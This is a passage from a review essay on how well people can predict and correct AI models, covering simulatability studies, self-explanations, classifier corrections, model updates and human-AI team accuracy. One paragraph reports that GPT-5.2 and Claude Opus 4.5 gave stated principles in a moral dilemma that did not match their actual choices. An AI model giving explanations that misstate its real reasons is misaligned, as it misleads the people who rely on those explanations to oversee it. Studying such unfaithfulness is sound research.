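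One starter question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 answered no, and explained that the statuettes have the wrong shape and are not made to be knocked over. The follow-up question was whether they could if modified to match the pins' size, shape and weight. The researchers produced follow-ups in seven ways, with 100 predictions per method in each round.

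| Follow-up question | Right without explanation | Right with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adds an "if" that changes the situation | 36% | 40% |
| Adds a relevant fact | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key word with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Strengthens or weakens a word such as "all" | 82% | 84% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
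| All (as reported) | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. Accuracy rose by 2 percentage points, about 14 more correct predictions out of 700.

A rough calculation shows whether 2 points can be told apart from zero. If the judgements were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.614 × 0.386 / 700 + 0.634 × 0.366 / 700) ≈ 0.026

or 2.6 points, which is more than the gain itself. The 95% interval runs from about −3 to +7 points. Comparing each prediction in the first round with its counterpart in the second could be more precise. Even then, a net gain of 14 would pass the usual threshold only if no more than about 50 of the 700 predictions had switched between right and wrong. Detecting a true gain of 2 points reliably would take roughly 9,000 independent judgements per round.

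The study did not show that explanations improve people's accuracy, but its data don't rule out a true gain of 6 or 7 points. The researchers write in their abstract that explanations "consistently improve" accuracy for both people and automated judges, which the data don't support for people. Their description in the results, "modest and uneven", is closer, though even a modest gain is unproven.

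The rise in confidence is much clearer and resembles the illusion of understanding in the loan experiment. The volunteers rated their confidence out of 5, not as a probability, so we can't tell exactly how overconfident they became, but someone who is nearly certain what a model will do has less reason to check.

Participants' written reasons show how an explanation can make a prediction worse. One participant had correctly predicted GPT-4's answer about how dangerous police work is, then switched to the wrong answer because of an explanation written for a question about mail carriers. The explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which the participant took to mean that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. The comparison sounded relevant but hadn't determined GPT-4's answer. The researchers say this type of case recurred but don't give a count.

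Explanations helped when they stated the consideration that the follow-up question depended on. For example, GPT-4 had mentioned a programme that gives free or cheaper school lunches to *eligible* students, and a participant used that to work out how GPT-4 would answer whether students are guaranteed lunch. When the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation didn't discuss, participants had to guess. Their accuracy on the "if" questions was well below 50% in the first round, so they were systematically misjudging GPT-4, and the explanations did little to correct this.

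### Language models as stand-ins for people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often have a program make the predictions instead. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes an early program that was trained separately for each task. It did relatively well with the explanations that had helped people, including those in Hase and Bansal's experiment. More recent studies use a language model instead. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but it only had to judge which answer an explanation implied.

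The 2026 study with 28 volunteers is less encouraging. Explanations raised people's accuracy by 2 points, but they raised the accuracy of the automated judges by about 30 points for GPT-3.5-turbo and 15 points for GPT-4.1. On questions that both answered, the judge's predictions matched people's about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The published breakdown implies that this figure is for GPT-3.5-turbo, and that GPT-4.1, the stronger judge, matched people only 57% of the time.

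Much of the judges' gain came from guessing more often. They could reply that they were unable to guess, which counted as a wrong prediction, while people always had to choose. On one set of follow-up questions, GPT-4.1 guessed on 76.8% without explanations and 91.9% with them. The share of its guesses that were right rose only from 86.0% to 88.1%, but its overall accuracy rose from 66.0% to 80.9%.

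A more basic problem is that a language model can often predict a classifier's output without using the explanation, as Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They had four fairly small language models predict the outputs of classifiers that sorted texts by, for instance, the writer's emotion or a person's occupation. The classifier had mislabelled half the test cases, so a language model that always gave the correct label would score 50%.

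On several datasets the simulators scored above 70% with only a description of the task and the names of the categories, before seeing any explanations or any of the classifier's answers. To score that high, they must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's errors, probably because the same texts are confusing for both. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions. For three similar occupations, they averaged 71.2% whether the explanations linked dentists to words like "teeth" or only listed academic words that counted against the label.

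Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class_0" prevents this shortcut but allows another. Poché and colleagues tested a fake explanation that gave only the category's real name. It contained no information about how the classifier worked, yet it outperformed every genuine method.

People can also take the first shortcut, giving their own answer as their prediction of the model's. An explanation may therefore improve predictions only slightly, either because it contained little information or because people didn't need it. In Poché and colleagues' tests, explanations made the clearest difference when the categories were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

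### Which kinds of explanation help an automated judge

Despite those warnings, automated judges are useful for comparing many explanations under the same conditions. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026), who also ran the study with 28 volunteers, had three small open models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the model's first answer.

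| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in exactly right predictions, in points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| An influential sentence and its key words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| A justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The highlighted evidence, reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
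| The most influential single word or phrase | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Neither isolated words nor smoother wording helped people predict the model, presumably because isolated words lack context. The large advantage of step-by-step reasoning is a new finding. Chen and colleagues and the January study found no clear difference between explanations written before the answer and those written after it. Length may partly explain the advantage, because the researchers asked for a concise justification.

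Hong and Roth also gave GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and had it predict a different model. Reasoning from Llama-3-8B added 24.0 points to predictions of Llama itself and an average of 18.2 points to predictions of the other two models. So about three quarters of the benefit came from help in understanding the passage. That help can be valuable, but it doesn't teach a person what distinguishes one model from another. They did not repeat this comparison with human participants.

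### The best case for self-explanations

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest evidence that self-explanations contain information about a model. The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most pairs came from records of real people, such as patients who might have heart disease. The two records in a pair differed in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. Five other language models were shown the first case and the tested model's answer, with or without its explanation, and predicted its answer to the second case.

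When predictions are already good, there is little room for improvement, so the researchers divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

**Normalized simulatability gain** = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for instance, the explanations have removed 9 of 30 points of error, a normalized gain of 30%.

Explanations from all 18 models improved prediction accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, with normalized gains of 11% to 37%. The shortcut that Poché and colleagues describe can't easily produce this result, because a predictor that ignored the explanations would do equally well without them.

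The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The normalized gain fell slightly, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 30.2% to 28.0% for the Claude models. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, which seems right because the differences are consistent across all five families. But explanations from outside models still produced 88 to 95% of the gain, so most of the benefit came from a sensible account of why any model might give that answer.

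*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single explanation is weak evidence of how a model works, because the model can give a different answer and a different explanation each time it is asked the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of this randomness for two models. For Gemma 3 27B, someone who always knew the model's most likely answer would reach a normalized gain of 91%, while the model's explanations produced a gain of 35%. Randomness therefore accounts for only a small part of the shortfall from 100%.

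Some explanations were badly misleading. On 6% to 15% of pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to have a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved, though its stated principle implied it would go straight again. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

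The normalized gain was lowest on these moral dilemmas, at 6%, and highest on diabetes records, at 43%. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, LIME likewise helped people predict the model on census records but not on film reviews. A record has a few named features, so an explanation can identify the one that mattered, and a person can see whether it has changed. This is harder with a review, where changing one word can alter the effect of all the others.

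The newest model whose self-explanations people worked with in these experiments was GPT-4, from 2023. Mayne and colleagues did not test people, but their pairs of records would suit human participants well. If participants were about as accurate as the 28 volunteers and gained as much as the predictors did, an experiment would need roughly 300 independent judgements per condition to detect the largest gain and 2,500 to detect the smallest.

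## What correcting a model does to the reviewer's picture of it

Once the dermatologist in the invented clinic sees that the classifier relied on a hair across a mole, she may want to correct the classifier as well as predict what it will do. Correcting it could teach her about it, since she has to work out what went wrong and may see what her correction changes. But a successful correction also changes the classifier, so what she knew before may no longer be true.

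### What different corrections require

| Correction | What the person has to know | What they see afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the label on a case | The right answer | Often nothing until developers retrain the model |
| Telling the model which features to use | Which features matter, and ideally which ones it uses now | Changed answers and confidence, if the program displays them |
| Editing a rule | What the rule measures, where its threshold should be and which other cases it affects | A comparison of before and after, if the program calculates one |

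Changing a label takes the least effort, but it doesn't show the model the reason for the correction. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, give the example of an engineer who moves a message about hockey from her colleague Bob into her sports folder. She has to hope that the email program learns from the topic, not the sender. If Bob's next message about work also ends up in the sports folder, she may not realise that her own correction caused it. Telling the program to look for the word "hockey" would avoid the ambiguity, but she would have to know that it sorts messages by their words.

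### Thinking less of a model after correcting it

In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) tested how correcting a system affects people's opinion of it. They showed 153 crowd workers three rounds of 30 pictures, with boxes where a system had supposedly detected human faces. Everyone said whether the system had handled each picture correctly. About half also had to fix its errors by deleting wrong boxes and drawing missing ones. The researchers told this group that the system would learn from their corrections between rounds, and added a 45-second wait to make this believable.

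In fact the system never learned anything. The researchers had made the boxes by hand and fixed the accuracy of each round in advance. Accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some people, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest. Each person saw 18 errors in total.

People who made corrections gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy and trusted it less (p < 0.01 for both). The researchers found no sign that this effect depended on whether accuracy rose or fell, although they had expected trust to rise when the system seemed to respond to corrections. People noticed the changes in accuracy, and those who saw it rise were more convinced that the system was using their corrections properly than those who saw it stay constant.

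The researchers suggest that errors became more memorable because fixing them took extra work. The promise of learning and the waits may have contributed too, since only the group that made corrections had them.

Lower trust is an improvement only if people would otherwise have trusted the system too much. Suppose the people who made no corrections estimated its accuracy at 88% on average, and those who made corrections estimated it at 82%. Correcting would then have brought people's estimates closer to the true accuracy of 80%. If the averages were 80% and 74%, correcting would have made the estimates less accurate. The reported tests show that one group's estimates were lower, but not which group's were more accurate. The trust ratings don't show this either, because there is no correct level of agreement with "The system performs reliably."

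Both groups saw the same number of errors and had to identify them, so making corrections gave people little new evidence about accuracy. Correcting the errors probably changed how much weight people gave them. The researchers asked only how often the system was wrong, so we can't tell whether the people who made corrections learned more about which faces it missed.

### Seeing a flaw and being able to act on it

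In *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues studied explanations and corrections together. They ran two experiments, each asking 180 crowd workers to imagine using a classifier to sort their boss's emails into "hockey" and "baseball". The first experiment's classifier was trained on 16 emails and sorted 76.5% of test emails correctly. The second's was trained on 200 and sorted 94.4% correctly.

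Each participant reviewed 20 emails and the classifier's label for each. Half also saw the three most influential words highlighted. A third of the participants could not give feedback, a third confirmed or corrected each label, and a third named three words the classifier should use. The researchers said the feedback would take effect after the 20th email.

With the weaker classifier, these shares of people agreed that they would feel frustrated using it:

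| Feedback | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 73% |
| Labels | 27% | 62% |
| Words | 23% | 48% |

With the weaker classifier, being able to give feedback reduced expected frustration, which was most common among people who saw explanations but couldn't give feedback. Explanations raised the share of people expecting frustration by 23 to 35 percentage points, whatever feedback they could give. Their comments were mostly about how poor the classifier was, although the researchers had expected people to be frustrated mainly because they couldn't fix the flaws they saw. With the stronger classifier, only 7% to 27% expected to be frustrated, and neither explanations nor feedback made a significant difference.

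Giving feedback increased trust in the weaker classifier, which seems to contradict Honeycutt and colleagues. This may be because these people had not yet seen what the classifier would do with their feedback, so they could still expect it to help. The two studies' results on perceived accuracy are more consistent, because people who named words for the weaker classifier rated it less accurate than people who gave no feedback did. With the stronger classifier, people who had to name words without seeing explanations also trusted it less than people who neither named words nor saw explanations.

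Afterwards, people predicted how the weaker classifier would label an email that it had got wrong before. Of those who had given feedback, 82% expected the right answer. So did 53% of those who had given none, although nothing had happened to change the classifier. Only 13% of those who gave no feedback pointed out that the classifier had nothing to learn from. Others thought that such programs improve with use, and one person in the second experiment expected improvement "as the machine gains consciousness".

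The feedback improved both classifiers when the researchers applied it after the experiment. The weaker classifier's average accuracy rose to 83.6% with people's labels and 86.2% with their words, cutting its errors by about 30% and 41%. The stronger one rose only to 95.1% and 95.8%. People were right to expect some improvement, but most of the weaker classifier's errors on new emails would have remained. Emails that people had corrected themselves were probably more likely to be classified correctly.

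### Explanatory debugging

Kulesza and colleagues make the strongest case that correcting a model can teach people how it works. Their program, EluciDebug, sorts messages about hockey and baseball into folders. For each message, it shows how much each word influenced the classifier and how the number of messages already in each folder affected the answer. Another display lists every word the classifier uses, with a bar for each topic. People can add or remove words, drag the bars up or down, and undo any change to the words. Arrows show how the classifier's confidence has changed, and a grey background marks messages that have switched topic.

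The classifier is simple enough for these displays to show nearly everything it does. It estimates how typical a word is of a topic like this:

**Probability of a word in a topic** = (p + F) / (sum of p + F over all the words)

F is how often the word appears in the topic's training messages, and p is an extra count, normally 1, that keeps the word's probability above zero. Dragging a word's bar changes its p. Suppose the classifier uses ten words, which appear 40 times in total in the hockey messages, and two of those are "playoff". The probability of "playoff" is then (1 + 2) / (10 + 40) = 6%. If a person raises its p to 6, the probability becomes (6 + 2) / (15 + 40) = 14.5%, so "playoff" counts more than twice as strongly towards hockey. The program adjusts p as people label more messages, so that earlier edits keep their influence.

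In the experiment, 77 people with little or no programming experience had 30 minutes to improve a classifier trained on ten messages. Forty used the full program, while the other 37 could only label messages and saw no explanations.

Afterwards, everyone took a test about a different classifier, which had supposedly learned about swimming and tennis from three short messages. They had to say how it would classify 12 new messages and why. A researcher graded only the reasons, without knowing which program each person had used.

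| Average result | Labels only | Explanations and word edits |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Words added, removed or adjusted | – | 61 |
| Classifier's score (F1, from 0 to 1) | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Its score if it used every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Mental model score, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |
| Obvious words, out of 8 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| Subtle words, out of 8 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
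| Sizes of the folders, out of 8 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

Most of the difference in mental models came from subtle words, which have no obvious connection to the topic. For example, if a training message about tennis happens to mention Tuesday, the program may count "Tuesday" towards tennis. People who had used the full program were much better at recognising this. But they hardly learned how folder sizes affected the answers, even though the program displayed this for every message. Most people in both groups got none of the questions about folder sizes right.

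The 5.4-point difference probably overstates what people had learned. During the test, those who had used the full program also got a display of the new classifier's important words, similar to the one they had worked with, and may have read some of the subtle words off it. The experiment also can't separate the effect of correcting the model from the effect of seeing explanations, because the comparison group had no explanations. A group that saw the explanations but could not edit the words would have shown how much the editing itself taught people.

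The test measured people's knowledge of how the classifier works, not their ability to predict its errors. Across both groups, people with better mental models tended to produce better classifiers, but the correlation was weak (0.28). When the classifier could use every word, the people who had only labelled messages produced the better classifier, because they had labelled so many.

### Previewing an edit

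*RuleEdit* (Lee and Teo, 2026) let people see the likely effect of a correction before they made it. The 21 participants were 9 stroke therapists and 12 health workers and students with less experience of stroke rehabilitation. They watched videos of people raising a hand to the mouth, as if drinking, and rated the quality of the movement. A small neural network also rated the movements, and simple rules compared single measurements, such as the distance from wrist to head, with thresholds. In one condition, the program warned participants when these rules contradicted the network, so the rules served as a kind of failure detector.

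Participants made 14 decisions with these warnings and 14 without, and the network was wrong on 4 of each 14.

| | Network's help only | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Right before seeing the network's rating | 67.7% | 67.9% |
| Right afterwards (team accuracy) | 69.7% | 82.0% |
| Accepted the network's rating when it was right | 88.1% | 95.2% |
| Accepted it when it was wrong | 58.4% | 37.9% |

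The abstract reports a gain of 14.16%, which compares people's decisions before and after they saw the network's rating and the warnings. The warnings added 12.3 percentage points compared with the network's help alone.

It isn't clear that participants learned where the network fails, because nobody tested them after removing the warnings. The three rules chosen for each aspect of movement scored about 0.91 on average on their own, while the network scored about 0.82. The 0.91 is probably too high, since the researchers had picked the rules for doing well on held-out cases. Even so, a warning may often have meant that a better predictor disagreed with the network, and participants could benefit from that without understanding either the rules or the network.

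Participants then corrected labels and edited rules, for instance by moving a threshold. The program always estimated how an edit would change accuracy. In one condition, it also drew a map showing how cases would move closer to or further from similar ones. The researchers measured the real effects after the sessions:

| Change in performance, in points | Estimate only | Estimate and map |
|---|---|---|
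| For the patient whose case prompted the edit | +11.5 | +36.4 |
| Across patients | +2.4 | −5.1 |

With the map, people made edits that suited the current patient much better but made the system worse across patients. A threshold that fits someone who always leans forward may be wrong for everyone else. Lee and Teo argue that previews improve people's mental models of how feedback changes the system, but they did not test this. A therapist who sees her edit fix one patient's ratings could easily conclude that she has improved the whole system.

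### When the model changes and the reviewer's knowledge doesn't

Even a successful correction leaves the reviewer with a model that she hasn't reviewed. Suppose the clinic's nurses have learned to check blurred photographs and accept the classifier's labels on sharp ones. The developers then retrain the classifier on the dermatologist's corrected labels, and it now handles blur well but mislabels some sharp photographs of scalps. The nurses will waste time on the blurred photographs and miss the new errors, even if the classifier makes fewer errors overall.

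In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how updating a model affects the people using it, with the assembly-line game in which Marvin advises players. After 75 of 150 rounds, they replaced a Marvin that was right 80% of the time with one that was right 85% of the time. For some players, the new Marvin made only some of the old one's errors. For instance, it had been wrong about blue squares and was now wrong only about small blue squares. These players' scores improved. For others, the new Marvin made errors on objects that the old one had got right, and their scores fell while they relearned when to reject its advice. The researchers estimated that these teams did worse than they would have with the old Marvin, but they based this on an earlier experiment and did not run a separate group without an update.

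They measure how well an update preserves what people can rely on:

**Compatibility** = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

The game's payments show how much this can matter. A player gains 4 cents for accepting right advice, loses 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and gets nothing for checking. Suppose there are 100 objects, and a player has learned to check exactly the 20 that the old Marvin gets wrong. In the last column, the new Marvin gets those 20 right but fails on 15 of the other 80.

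| | Old Marvin | Compatible update | Incompatible update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 85 | 85 |
| Right both before and after the update | – | 80 | 65 |
| Compatibility | – | 100% | 81% |
| Earnings if the player keeps the old rule | $3.20 | $3.20 | $0.20 |
| Earnings once the player has learned the new errors | $3.20 | $3.40 | $3.40 |

Both updates are equally accurate and equally valuable to a player who has learned the new errors. A player who hasn't yet learned them is left with only $0.20 under the incompatible update, because 65 right answers earn $2.60 and 15 wrong ones lose $2.40.

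Updates to real classifiers can have low compatibility too. *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (Bansal, 2021) describes tests of classifiers trained on 200 examples and then again on 5,000. For predictions of repeat offending, credit risk and death in hospital, compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%, although the AUC always improved.

The 40% came from a classifier for hospital deaths whose AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but a higher AUC doesn't necessarily mean more correct yes-or-no answers. With compatibility that low, the new version can be correct more often than the old one only if the old one was correct less than about 63% of the time. Some of the apparent disruption may therefore come from a change in the classifier's threshold for answering yes. A classifier trained on 200 examples is also cruder than most that people would rely on, so ordinary updates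 may change less.

Developers can make updates more compatible by changing what they penalise in training:

**Total penalty** = ordinary penalty for errors + λ × penalty for errors on cases the old version got right

If λ is zero, training proceeds as normal. Raising λ penalises new errors more heavily, but usually lowers overall accuracy somewhat. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, adapted the penalty to individual users, and report that this improved the trade-off by about 20% on average and by up to 300% for some users. Personalising the penalty makes sense because a new error does the most harm where each user has learned to stop checking.

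People may not look for new errors in a corrected model unless someone warns them. In Smith-Renner and colleagues' first experiment, participants predicted only four times in total that the classifier would now mislabel an email like one it had previously labelled correctly. They expected corrections to remove errors and rarely considered that corrections could also add them.

### Updates to language models

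A company can replace the language model behind a chatbot without any correction from its users, so they may not know that they have something to relearn. Judging by Stringham and colleagues' results, someone who still applied a lesson about GPT-3.5-turbo's failure patterns in school mathematics would mostly be too cautious with GPT-4o, which had fewer such patterns.

Compatibility measures how often a newer model still correctly answers the questions its predecessor got right, which the number of failure patterns doesn't show. Researchers could calculate it by giving both versions the same questions, but they would have to allow for randomness. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, independently on each run, two runs of the same version will have a compatibility of about 80%. The useful figure is therefore how much lower compatibility is between the two versions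 than between two runs of the old one.

Researchers could measure the effect on people by letting participants practise predicting one version's failures, then switching some of them to a newer version. They could tell only half of those people about the switch, to test whether a notice is enough to make them question what they had learned.

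## When better understanding leads to better decisions

A dermatologist who knows that the clinic's classifier fails on blurred photographs still has to diagnose the moles in them herself. If she can't see the mole clearly either, knowing about the fault won't improve her diagnosis, although it may prompt her to ask for a new photograph.

Ideally, a person uses the model on cases where they would do worse alone. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this strategy-graded reliance. It depends on who was more likely to be right given what the person could know beforehand, not on how the case turned out.

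### The most that predicting failures can add

Suppose the clinic gets a model that names one of ten skin conditions, and a nurse uses it on 100 cases. The model gets 20 wrong, and the nurse alone would get 5 of those 20 right. Even if she foresaw every failure, accepted the 80 right answers and diagnosed the other 20 cases herself, she would get 85 cases right, only 5 more than if she had accepted every answer.

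**Best possible team accuracy** = A + (1 − A) × q

The possible gain over the model is (1 − A) × q, where A is the model's accuracy and q is the share of its errors that the person would get right alone. This gain therefore shrinks as models improve. If the model got only 5 cases wrong, the same nurse could add about one right diagnosis.

Fok and Weld give an example in which two people, Avery and Blake, can tell equally well when an AI is right. The AI chooses among 1,000 categories and is right 10% of the time. Working alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Both accept the AI's answer exactly when it is right, which raises their accuracy to 82% and 55%.

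The limit applies when a person who expects the model to be wrong can only rely on her own diagnosis. If there are only two possible answers, she could instead choose the one the model didn't give. She might also pass the case to a colleague, whose skill would then set the limit.

Real people miss some failures and expect some that don't happen. Suppose the nurse starts out about as good at predicting failures as the untrained people who tried to predict Vicki. She diagnoses a case herself whenever she expects the model to fail, and on her own she would correctly diagnose 60% of the cases that the model gets right. A lesson then doubles the share of failures she predicts, but also makes her slightly more likely to expect a failure when the model is right.

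| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Model's failures foreseen | 6 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Model's successes foreseen | 64 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Balanced accuracy of her predictions | 55% | 67.5% |
| Her own right diagnoses where the model was right | 9.6 | 12 |
| Her own right diagnoses where the model was wrong | 1.5 | 3 |
| Team accuracy | 75.1% | 75.0% |

Her decisions are no better, even though her predictions are much better. This may partly explain why Stringham and colleagues found an effect of teaching on exam questions when Mozannar and colleagues had found none.

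The nurse would have done better to accept every answer from the model. After the lesson, she expects the model to fail on 32 cases, but it is right on 20 of them and she is right on only 15. A person can be more likely than the model to make a mistake, even on cases where the model often fails.

### Choosing a measure

| Purpose | Suitable measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Testing whether people have learned where a model fails | Failure prediction | Whether they can do anything about a failure |
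| Planning for particular mistakes | Knowledge prediction | Whether people would notice the mistake in use |
| Deciding whether people should work with the model | Team accuracy, compared with the person alone and the model alone | Why the team does well or badly |
| Finding out why a team does badly | Overreliance and under-reliance | Whether the person could have done better |

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) object in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* that people rarely have to predict a model's output in real life. This is a fair objection for someone who sees the output anyway and has to decide what to do with it. But a clinic manager who chooses which photographs go to the classifier has to predict where it will fail. Predicting the exact output is useful to a developer building a safeguard, because a model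 that wrongly answers "harmless" needs a different safeguard from one that wrongly answers "suspicious".

Team accuracy is closest to what the clinic cares about, but it depends on the person's medical skill and the model's accuracy as well as her knowledge of the model. The possible gain is often only a few percentage points, so a small experiment that finds no improvement is weak evidence that people learned nothing.

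Overreliance is the easiest of these measures to misread. Suppose, as Fok and Weld do, that a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. Accepting the AI's answer is sensible, but it counts as overreliance whenever the AI is wrong. A person can also reduce overreliance to zero by rejecting every answer. Overreliance is evidence of poor judgement only if people would probably have done better on those cases without the AI.

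### Explanations and team accuracy

In an experiment with photographs of meals, Buçinca and colleagues found that people judged fat content correctly 46% of the time alone, 68% with the AI's recommendations and 74% when the AI also gave explanations. Accepting every recommendation would have been correct 75% of the time. People relied less on the AI's wrong recommendations when the explanations showed similar meals than when they listed ingredients, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation.

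In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that earlier experiments had mostly used an AI far more accurate than the participants, who could therefore improve just by agreeing with it more often. In all eight studies they compared, the AI alone did better than the human-AI team. Their own experiments, with 1,626 crowd workers, used cases on which the AI (a version of the 2019 language model RoBERTa) was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from law school admission tests.

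On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words explaining the answer were right 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing confidence alone on any of the three tasks. They made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong.

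The AI's confidence may have left little for explanations to add. Seven of the AI's eight errors on the beer reviews were among the 25 reviews, out of 50, on which it was less confident. Someone who accepted its answers on the other 25 and judged the less confident 25 without its help, with 82% accuracy, would have scored (24 + 20.5) / 50 = 89%, the same as the participants.

The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for both answers when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with it less on those cases, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. The researchers suggest one reason: people who doubt the AI still have to solve the case themselves. That fits the law questions, where people who rejected the AI's answer had three other options to choose from. The reviews had only two possible labels, so rejecting a wrong one was enough to get the right one, and people must also have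 rejected some right labels.

### Whether a person can check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only if it helps the person check the answer. If an AI claims that a maze has a way out and draws the path, anyone can check the claim by following the path. A sentence from a trusted encyclopedia likewise lets a person check an answer about Einstein's birthplace. Highlighted words in a film review don't help a person check the AI's answer, because an AI can highlight every compliment in a review that ends by calling the film terrible.

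Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In five, people given explanations did better than either people or the AI alone, apparently because of the explanations. All five used explanations that let people check the AI's answer. This suggests that being able to check the answer helps, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed checking. They also count as a success a quiz experiment that appears to be the same one Bansal and colleagues had listed as showing no such gain, even though the two papers share two authors.

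A larger review, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), also suggests that human-AI teams rarely beat both of their members. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were in tasks that involved making decisions. Combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI to begin with, and to lose when the AI was better. We would expect this from the nurse's example, since a weaker partner who can't pick out the errors mostly overrules right answers.

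Knowing a model's failure patterns is probably most useful when a person can check some of its answers but not all of them. Someone who could check every answer effortlessly would not need to know where the model fails, and someone who cannot check any would benefit only if they had a better alternative to the model.

### Fraud analysts and the price of a mistake

Amarasinghe and colleagues tested explanations on people doing their normal job. Three professional analysts reviewed online purchases that a random forest model had scored as neither clearly safe nor clearly fraudulent. About 15% were fraudulent. The analysts could approve a purchase, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. They reviewed 500 purchases under each condition. Some conditions showed the six features that had most influenced the model's score, according to LIME or one of two similar methods. Two others showed fake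 explanations made of random or irrelevant features.

The researchers measured the cost of mistakes by dividing the revenue lost through wrong decisions by the revenue that perfect decisions would have earned. Approving a fraudulent purchase cost three times its value, and declining an honest customer's purchase cost 0.8 times its value.

| What the analysts saw | Right decisions | Frauds caught | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision |
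|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Details and the model's score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With TreeSHAP explanations | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter explanations | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| With LIME explanations | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| With random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

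None of the three genuine methods significantly improved decisions over showing the score alone. They made the analysts slower but more confident in their decisions. With LIME, analysts were the most accurate but also lost the most revenue. These differences could be due to chance, but they show how accuracy can be misleading. An analyst who approved every purchase would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were under any condition. But she would also have lost about 13% of the revenue, assuming all purchases had the same value.

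The study had only three analysts, who went through the conditions in roughly the same order, so practice could have affected the results. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the drop from 49% to 39% caught amounts to about eight purchases. The study is therefore better evidence against a large benefit than against a small one.

An earlier experiment with the same analysts and explanation methods, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), reached a different conclusion. In that experiment, the score alone made analysts faster but much less accurate, and explanations restored most of the lost accuracy. Half the purchases were fraudulent, and analysts could not pass on doubtful cases. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed both conditions and several others, so nobody can tell which change led to the different conclusion.

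Pointing people to evidence about the case may work better than explaining the model. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes an experiment in which people matched documents, as a stand-in for matching scientific papers with reviewers. Standard explanations led to worse decisions than the model's score alone. Highlighting passages the two documents had in common led to better ones, presumably because people could judge the match from those passages.

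### Cases unlike the training data

One might expect people to add the most where a model has a knowledge gap. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) deliberately created such gaps in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*. For one task, they trained a simple model on defendants aged 25 or over to predict who would break the terms of pretrial release. They then tested both the model and crowd workers on defendants under 25 as well as older ones.

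| Right predictions | Defendants aged 25 or over | Younger defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 68.4% | 55.0% |
| People alone | 60.9% | 55.9% |

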